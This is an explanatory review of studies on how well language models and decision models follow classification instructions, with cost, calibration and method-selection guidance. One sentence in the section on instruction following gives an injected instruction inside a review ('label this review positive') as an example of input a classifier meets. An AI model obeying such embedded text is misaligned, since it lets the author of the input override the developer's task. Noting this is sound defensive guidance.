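In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) reversed the task by changing a word or two in the prompt. They asked for the incorrect answer to a question, or for an unnatural ending to a story, and used label scoring to see which option the model ranked highest. They tested OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and T0 on nine datasets.

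Larger models did better on the original prompts and worse on the negated ones, and the average of the two stayed at about 50%. A model that ignores the negation would produce this pattern. If it gives the original prompt's correct answer 80% of the time on both versions, it scores 80% on the original and 20% on the negated one. If a larger model gives that answer 90% of the time, it scores 90% and 10%. The larger models' lower scores on negated prompts therefore don't necessarily mean that they handled negation worse, since giving the original prompt's correct answer more often would also lower those scores.

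Three 13-year-olds did the same kind of exercise on three of the datasets, and the best method was 31.3 points behind them. Fine-tuning small models on negated prompts improved their results on those prompts but worsened their results on the original prompts by about as much.

In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) kept the tasks the same but changed the labels. They told models to answer with the usual words, with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", or with the usual words reversed, so that "negative" stood for a positive review. GPT-4 handled arbitrary words almost as well as the usual ones. Its average score was 15.7 points lower with reversed labels, and it did about as well as random guessing when the prompt swapped the class names themselves. It could still follow reversed labels on some tasks, including sentiment. Demonstrations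 with reversed labels had also had only a limited effect on earlier models, but here the prompt explicitly stated the new meanings.

### When an option's name overrides its definition

In a decision model, the developer gives each option a name and a definition. Suppose a company wants to escalate refund requests from customers on its most expensive plan. It can name the option "escalate", but only the definition contains the rule. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested whether the name or the definition determines the answer. The tests covered three versions of Laya and another open decision model, VON, all with fewer than half a billion weights, and ordinary language models with up to 8 billion.

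The table shows accuracy on 833 examples from three public datasets, for one version of Laya and for VON.

| What the options contain | Laya | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Class names and definitions | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Class names only | 85.6 | 51.0 |
| "A", "B" and definitions | 79.7 | 85.1 |
| "A", "B" and no definitions | 56.9 | 51.0 |
| Definitions under the names of other classes | 13.6 | 85.1 |

Deleting the definitions did not change Laya's results as long as it had the class names. It reached 79.7% with the definitions alone, so it could use them, but it followed the names when the two conflicted. Mishra and colleagues had seen the same tendency with codebook definitions in ordinary prompts.

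On these datasets, a name like "positive" already gives the model most of the information it needs. Azizi and colleagues therefore generated support tickets for which only the definition contained the rule. Laya's accuracy was 74.2% with the options named "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were renamed "A" and "B". The meaningful names had interfered with the model's use of the rule. Renaming the options also raised accuracy for ordinary language models used with label scoring, by 12 points for a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and 15 for Mistral-7B. This problem differs from a general preference for one answer, which exists even when the options have no definitions.

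The cause was how the programs write the options into the model's input. Laya's program writes "escalate:" followed by the definition, while VON's writes only the definition and uses the name to label the result. Azizi and colleagues changed this one expression in both programs without changing the models' weights. Without the names, Laya scored 89.1% on the tickets, whatever the options were called. Removing the names guaranteed identical scores, because the model now received the same input each time, but it didn't guarantee high accuracy. On the public datasets, where the names are useful, removing them lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 80.7%.

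Adding the names to VON's input lowered its accuracy with definitions under the wrong names from 85.1% to 22.8%. On the tickets, however, VON scored only 3.3 points lower with meaningful names than with "A" and "B". The effect also depends on the model. In a study by Sun and colleagues that Tang and Zheng reviewed, changing the names of yes-or-no options reversed 76.9% of Laya's decisions but only 19.5% of Open-Jev's, although both models read the names.

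### A test with two requests

Azizi and colleagues propose a test that needs no labelled data and no access to the model's weights:

1. Send the model a text and a question, with the usual option names and definitions.
2. Send the same request again with the options renamed "A", "B" and so on. Each definition stays with its option.
3. Match the options by their definitions and compare the probabilities.

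If the probabilities are the same, the names have no effect and the definitions must be complete. If they differ, the names are influencing the decision, and a developer who has put the rule in the definitions should try neutral names. Neutral names can lower accuracy when the original names describe the classes well, as in the public datasets, so the developer should test both sets of names on labelled examples.

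It is better to compare probabilities than final decisions, and to use more than one text. On the support tickets, renaming changed only 19% of Laya's decisions, so the decisions before and after renaming would usually have matched on a single ticket. A hosted model may give different answers to identical requests. Sun and colleagues found that up to 1.33% of Jev's decisions changed between two identical runs, so it is worth repeating the first request unchanged to see how much the probabilities vary by chance.

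Telling the model to ignore the names raised accuracy on the tickets by only 1.4 points. A confidence threshold doesn't catch the errors either, because when names contradicted definitions, Laya's most confident answers were the most likely to be wrong.

Passing the test doesn't show that a model follows the wording of the question. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions, VON's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 26.3% and Laya's from 64.2% to 35.8%. Each model's two figures add up to about 100%, as they did for Jang and colleagues, because the models nearly always gave the same answer to a question and its opposite. Adding a warning about the negation made no real difference. Developers who use such models are better off phrasing their questions without negation.

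All the models in the study were open, and most were small. Azizi and colleagues did not test Jev, though Sun and colleagues had found that renaming options changes Jev's answers too. The support tickets were artificial, and different definitions could have given different numbers. The study did not include the leading general models, so the negation results can't be extended to them.

### What counts as following an instruction

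High accuracy alone doesn't show that a model follows an instruction, because the model might have done the same task without one. Without the question about grammar, T0++ would have seemed to follow "Are we justified in saying". A better test uses cases where following the instruction would give a different answer from the model's usual behaviour, as Webson and colleagues did with their misleading prompts.

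Low accuracy isn't conclusive either, since a person can understand an instruction and still find the task too hard. Webson and Pavlick therefore distinguish a lack of competence from a lack of compliance. Laya's results with "A" and "B" show that the model could apply the definitions, so its errors with meaningful names were not due to a lack of ability.

Contradictory requests are harder to judge. If an option is called "negative" and its definition says "the reviewer was satisfied", a person might reasonably suspect a mistake in the form. Azizi and colleagues accept this objection and base their argument on the comparison between meaningful and neutral names, where the request contains no contradiction. The objection applies less to Li and colleagues, who explicitly told the model how to use the reversed words.

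A practical standard for classification is that changing one rule should change the labels it applies to and no others. In the restaurant review prompt, the rule for reviews with both praise and complaints is to go by the reviewer's own conclusion. A developer could change this rule to label all such reviews "unclear", then run both versions on 100 reviews. Suppose 20 of them are mixed and end with a clear conclusion. Those 20 labels should change to "unclear" and the other 80 should stay the same. If only 10 of the 20 change, the model is applying the new rule half of the time. If 15 of the other 80 also change, the edit has affected labels it shouldn't have. The text to be classified can also contain instructions, such as "label this review positive", which the model should treat as part of the review.

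## Choosing between a prompt, a decision model and a trained classifier

A company that wants to sort customer messages can write a prompt for a general language model, give a decision model a closed list of answers, or train an encoder classifier on labelled messages. The best choice depends on how many labelled messages it has, how much its categories differ from the everyday meanings of their names, how many messages it receives and whether it needs probabilities. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare these options directly, though stronger models have since replaced many of the ones they tested.

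### Without labelled data

A company without its own labels can use a classifier that someone else trained on similar texts. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, compared such classifiers with zero-shot systems on ten datasets of social-media texts in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. The task was to label each text as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They ran every zero-shot system with four versions of the question. They also trained two encoders that already specialised in emotions, XLM-EMO and a model from tabularisai, on each dataset and tested them on all the others. The table shows average macro-F1 over the ten datasets.

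| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 0.708 |
| OpenAI Decisions (decision model) | 0.707 |
| GPT-6 Luna (language model) | 0.706 |
| Strands Decider 2B (open decision model) | 0.669 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (open language model) | 0.571 |
| tabularisai encoder, trained on the same dataset | 0.717 |
| tabularisai encoder, trained on a different dataset | 0.553 |

The three best zero-shot systems beat the borrowed tabularisai encoder by about 15 points and the borrowed XLM-EMO by about 8 points on the eight datasets XLM-EMO had not seen. The lead over XLM-EMO may not hold on new datasets. Further training on labels from another source can even lower a classifier's score. The published XLM-EMO scored 0.616, and it scored 0.596 after further training on a different emotion dataset.

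The decision format added no accuracy. OpenAI's decision service, which runs GPT-6 Luna, classified as well as the model itself but about five times as fast. Strands Decider beat Qwen3.5-2B, which comes from the same base model, by almost 10 points. When Piccolo and colleagues used label scoring to give Qwen the same output format, its score did not change, so Strands Decider's advantage came from its training. This agrees with Tang and Zheng's audit.

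Someone who wants to run a small model locally has two further options, embedding models and rerankers. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program computes the lists for the class descriptions once, then assigns each new text to the class with the closest list. A reranker processes the text and one class description together and returns a relevance score. It can compare the two word by word, but like an entailment classifier it has to run once per class for each text, while an embedding model runs only once per text.

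Aarab tested 38 models on 22 English datasets without any training on them. The table shows the macro-F1 of the best model of each type.

| Model | Sentiment | Topic | Intent | Emotion | All 22 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker (Qwen3-Reranker-8B) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Instruction-tuned model (Mistral Nemo, 12 billion weights) | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Embedding model (GTE-large) | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
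| Entailment classifier (DeBERTa-v3-large) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Mistral Nemo ranks second because half of the datasets are about topics. If the four kinds of task counted equally, it would tie with the much smaller embedding model at 0.59, and the reranker would still lead with 0.69. Aarab included no model above 12 billion weights, so the ranking doesn't extend to GPT-6 Luna or anything stronger.

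### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

In Piccolo and colleagues' tests, the three best zero-shot systems scored on average about one point below encoders trained on the target dataset. None of these differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't show the methods are equal, because a test with too few texts can miss a real difference.

To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Piccolo and colleagues set this margin at 2 points. The 90% interval for the difference between OpenAI's decision service and GPT-6 Luna ran from −0.5 to +0.7 points, which is inside the margin, so the two are equivalent by this standard. The interval for Jev and the tabularisai encoder ran from −4.0 to +0.7, so Jev could be as good as the encoder or 4 points worse. In the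 comparison with XLM-EMO, the gap could be almost 5 points.

The study could not have shown equivalence with trained encoders, because the intervals for those comparisons were 4.5 to 5.8 points wide and the equivalence range, from −2 to +2, is only 4 points wide. Even if the true difference were zero, showing equivalence would have required test sets four to seven times as large.

For someone with one particular task, a published average can't replace a test on their own texts, because results vary widely between datasets. The three zero-shot systems were 13 to 16 points better than the trained encoders on BRIGHTER, a set of German Reddit posts, and 17 to 22 points worse on GoEmotions, a set of English Reddit posts. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a new dataset, the difference between Jev and the tabularisai encoder could be anywhere from −22 to +20 points.

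### How many labels it takes to overtake a decision model

Le Scao and Rush measured how many labelled examples a prompt is worth. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, applied the same idea to Jev. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, on 100 to 5,000 labelled examples and on the full training sets, and a low-rank adapter for Qwen3.5-4B on 100, 500 and 2,500 examples. They counted a trained model as overtaking Jev at the smallest number of labels for which the whole 95% interval for its macro-F1 minus Jev's was above zero. The ranges in the table run from the last number of labels that failed this test to the first that passed it.

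| Task | Classes | Jev | DeBERTa, all training data | Labels DeBERTa needs | Labels the adapter needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Type of question | 6 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant (HWU64) | 64 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
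| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 150 | 0.98 | 0.98 | More than 14,939 | 500–2,500 |

The number of labels rises with the number of classes, but the number of classes may not be the cause. Jev also leaves much less room for improvement on assistant requests than on hate speech, and the datasets differ in subject and length.

With few labels and many classes, the choice of model to train matters a lot. On CLINC150 with 100 labels, 50 of the 150 classes had no training example, and DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev. The Qwen adapter scored only 2.6 points below Jev, because Qwen can already use the names and descriptions of the classes.

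These numbers leave out some of the labels used, and Perez and colleagues had found a similar omission in earlier work. Iqbal and colleagues chose training settings with 498 to 2,994 further labelled examples per dataset. When they repeated the experiment and held back a fifth of each budget to choose the settings, DeBERTa overtook Jev at the same points as before, but the adapter now only matched Jev on CLINC150.

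### Categories with their own conventions

Training helps most where a category means something that its name doesn't convey. In GoEmotions, "joy" combines many more specific positive emotions. Jev classified 306 of the 2,034 "joy" texts as anger, while the encoder trained on the dataset did so for 126. But GoEmotions also has by far the largest training set of the ten, with 24,802 texts, so the amount of data could equally explain the encoder's lead. BRIGHTER has 1,388 training texts, which may be why the encoders did badly there, though neither approach had a clear advantage on two Italian datasets of about that size.

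*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division between tasks. The study compared trained encoders with nine prompted models on texts in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. Most of the prompted models matched or beat the encoder at classifying the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, a task with three familiar labels. The encoders beat most of the prompted models at classifying web genres and topics, where annotators had followed detailed guidelines for 8 to 22 categories. Across all the test sets, GPT-5 and GPT-4o ranked slightly above the encoders, and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly below.

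The news-topic encoder did well even though a language model, rather than people, had labelled its training data. It is also much faster than that model. On parliamentary topics, an encoder took 0.02 seconds per text, while most prompted models took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds and GPT-5 took 5.5. The paper describes the encoder as three to seven times as fast as most of the models, but these figures make it 30 to 70 times as fast.

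A large language model isn't necessarily the best choice for a specialised subject. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) tested models on choosing articles for 15 medical literature reviews, in which relevant articles are rare, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Zero-shot prompts reached just over 0.4 and prompts with demonstrations almost 0.5. Fine-tuned encoders reached 0.5, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees based on word counts, reached 0.55. The prompted models were small or old by current standards, the newest being GPT-4.1 mini and nano.

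Further training as a decision model can also make a model follow a dataset's labelling conventions less closely. Iqbal and colleagues compared Nimble-9B with Qwen3.5-9B, the same model without Nimble's adapter. On financial sentiment, Nimble scored 12 points lower than Qwen. It labelled 285 of the 565 neutral sentences as positive, while Qwen labelled 159 of them as positive. The dataset's labels take an investor's point of view, and Nimble's synthetic training examples may have been based on a different notion of good news.

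A good prompt may perform better than these comparisons show. Piccolo and colleagues described each emotion with about six words, such as "happiness" and "amusement" for joy, and Iqbal and colleagues used one sentence per class. Neither group tried a codebook with rules for unclear cases, which improved agreement in Nakamura and colleagues' work.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

In Iqbal and colleagues' tests, each model chose among 3 to 22 options, and the correct one was always among them. They divided the 150 classes of CLINC150 into eight groups and offered only the group that contained the answer, but a real system would have to find that group first.

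When a simple classifier chose the group, it picked the wrong one for 6 to 7% of the messages, and every system lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy. These errors were partly detectable from the trained encoder's confidence, which averaged only 42 to 51% when the right option was missing. The systems based on language models still had confidence scores of 70 to 84%, so a threshold of 0.7 would have let many of these wrong answers through. Developers should therefore test a system on messages that fit none of the options, with a "none of these" option in the list.

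Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, shorten the list differently. A strong model writes a definition and search terms for every class once, along with rules for telling similar classes apart. For each new text, a search picks the most likely classes and the most relevant rules, and a small model makes the choice. If the preparation costs C and each text costs c, the cost per text for T texts is

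C / T + c

If preparation costs $50, for example, it adds 5 cents per text for 1,000 texts and 0.005 cents per text for a million. With Qwen3.5-4B as the small model, the method outperformed the tested alternatives on all four datasets, which have 38 to 150 classes. The method can't choose the right class if the search leaves it out, so a developer should measure how often that happens.

### When class frequencies change

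Needing probabilities isn't enough to decide between a decision model and a trained encoder. In Piccolo and colleagues' study, the expected calibration error was about 0.09 for the decision models and about 0.13 for the encoders trained on the target data. After temperature scaling with labelled texts, it was about 0.04 to 0.05 for all of them.

Molas's point about two companies with different shares of spam also applies to one company whose mix of messages changes. Suppose complaints rise from 10% to 40% of messages after a service outage, while each kind of message still reads as it did before. A program can adjust for the change by multiplying the probability of each class by that class's new share, dividing by its old share and rescaling the results to add up to one. This turns a 0.30 probability of a complaint into 0.72.

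The new shares are usually unknown, but a program can estimate them without labels. It starts with the old shares as its estimate, corrects the probabilities of all new messages, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing. For a zero-shot model, Iqbal and colleagues used the model's average probabilities on earlier messages as the old shares.

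They simulated changes by drawing test examples in different proportions. Averaged over 2,000 moderate changes, Jev's calibration error grew at most one point more than DeBERTa's on any of the five datasets. On financial sentiment, they set a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of the answers. Jev's error rate among accepted answers rose only from 20.5% to 20.9% on average, while DeBERTa's was about 8% before any change, so the choice of model mattered far more than the change. Individual changes could still have severe effects, and one raised Jev's error rate on hate speech by 22 points.

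The correction without labels reduced Jev's calibration error on hate speech only from 0.271 to 0.254, while a method that also used labelled examples reduced it to 0.071. A company that relies on a threshold should therefore label a fresh sample after a major change. The simulation doesn't cover changes in the wording of messages, which in practice may happen along with changes in their frequencies.

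### The cost of a million messages

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three trained encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa). The table shows costs per million requests at January 2026 prices, and the ranges cover all the models and prompts tested.

| Dataset | Best encoder, macro-F1 | Best prompt, macro-F1 | Cost of encoders | Cost of prompts |
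|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

Demonstrations often improved scores too little to justify the longer prompt. On AG News, they more than tripled the prompt's length, but raised GPT-4o's score by 1.7 points and lowered Claude's by 0.8.

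Decision models have since removed most of this difference in running costs. At the prices Willison gives, processing a million messages of 200 tokens each costs $8.40 with Jev and $20 with OpenAI's service. Adding 300 tokens of class definitions to each request raises the costs to $21 and $50, because the definitions are charged as input.

The encoder costs also leave out training and labels, and these encoders were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled texts. Assuming a person labels a message in 30 seconds and costs $30 an hour, each label costs 25 cents. Labelling 500 messages would then cost $125, which is 6 to 15 times as much as having a decision model classify a million messages without definitions. Labelling 25,000 would cost $6,250.

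At these prices, saving on fees is a poor reason to train a classifier, but higher accuracy can be a good one. Over a million messages, one extra percentage point of accuracy means 10,000 fewer errors. If staff take one minute to correct each misrouted message, that saves about $5,000 at the same hourly rate. Other reasons to train an encoder are that answers must arrive within a few hundredths of a second, texts must not leave the company, or results must stay reproducible when a provider changes its model.

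### In what order to try the methods

1. Label 500 messages drawn at random from real traffic. Use 200 to develop the system and keep 300 for a final test. Decide in advance what score would be good enough. Have two people label the first 100 independently, and stop if they often disagree. The category definitions then need work before any model can be judged by them. If an important class is rare, collect extra examples of it, since a class with a 2% share will appear only about ten times in 500 messages.

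2. Test a zero-shot baseline on the 200 development messages. Try a decision model and a general language model with the same definitions and at least three wordings of the question, and include a "none of these" option. Read the errors and correct the definitions where they are unclear. Stop if the score is above the target by more than chance could explain. For an accuracy of 90% on 200 messages, chance accounts for about 4 points either way.

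3. Add demonstrations, using labelled messages outside the 200, and compare the two prompts on the messages where exactly one of them is right. Suppose the new prompt is right on 20 of these and the old one on 8. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the gain is probably real. With 14 and 10, it could easily be chance. Keep the demonstrations only if the gain is clear and worth the longer prompt, and stop if the score now meets the target.

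4. Label a further 500 messages for training if the target is still out of reach. Train a low-rank adapter on an open model first, particularly if there are many classes, and an encoder if speed matters. Train once on half of the new labels and once on all of them. If the second half adds less than a point, stop labelling, because the next 500 will probably add little too. Use the trained model only if it clearly beats the best prompt on the development messages.

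5. Run the chosen system once on the 300 test messages. If it misses the target there, send uncertain cases to a person or lower the target. Any later change to the prompt requires a new test set.
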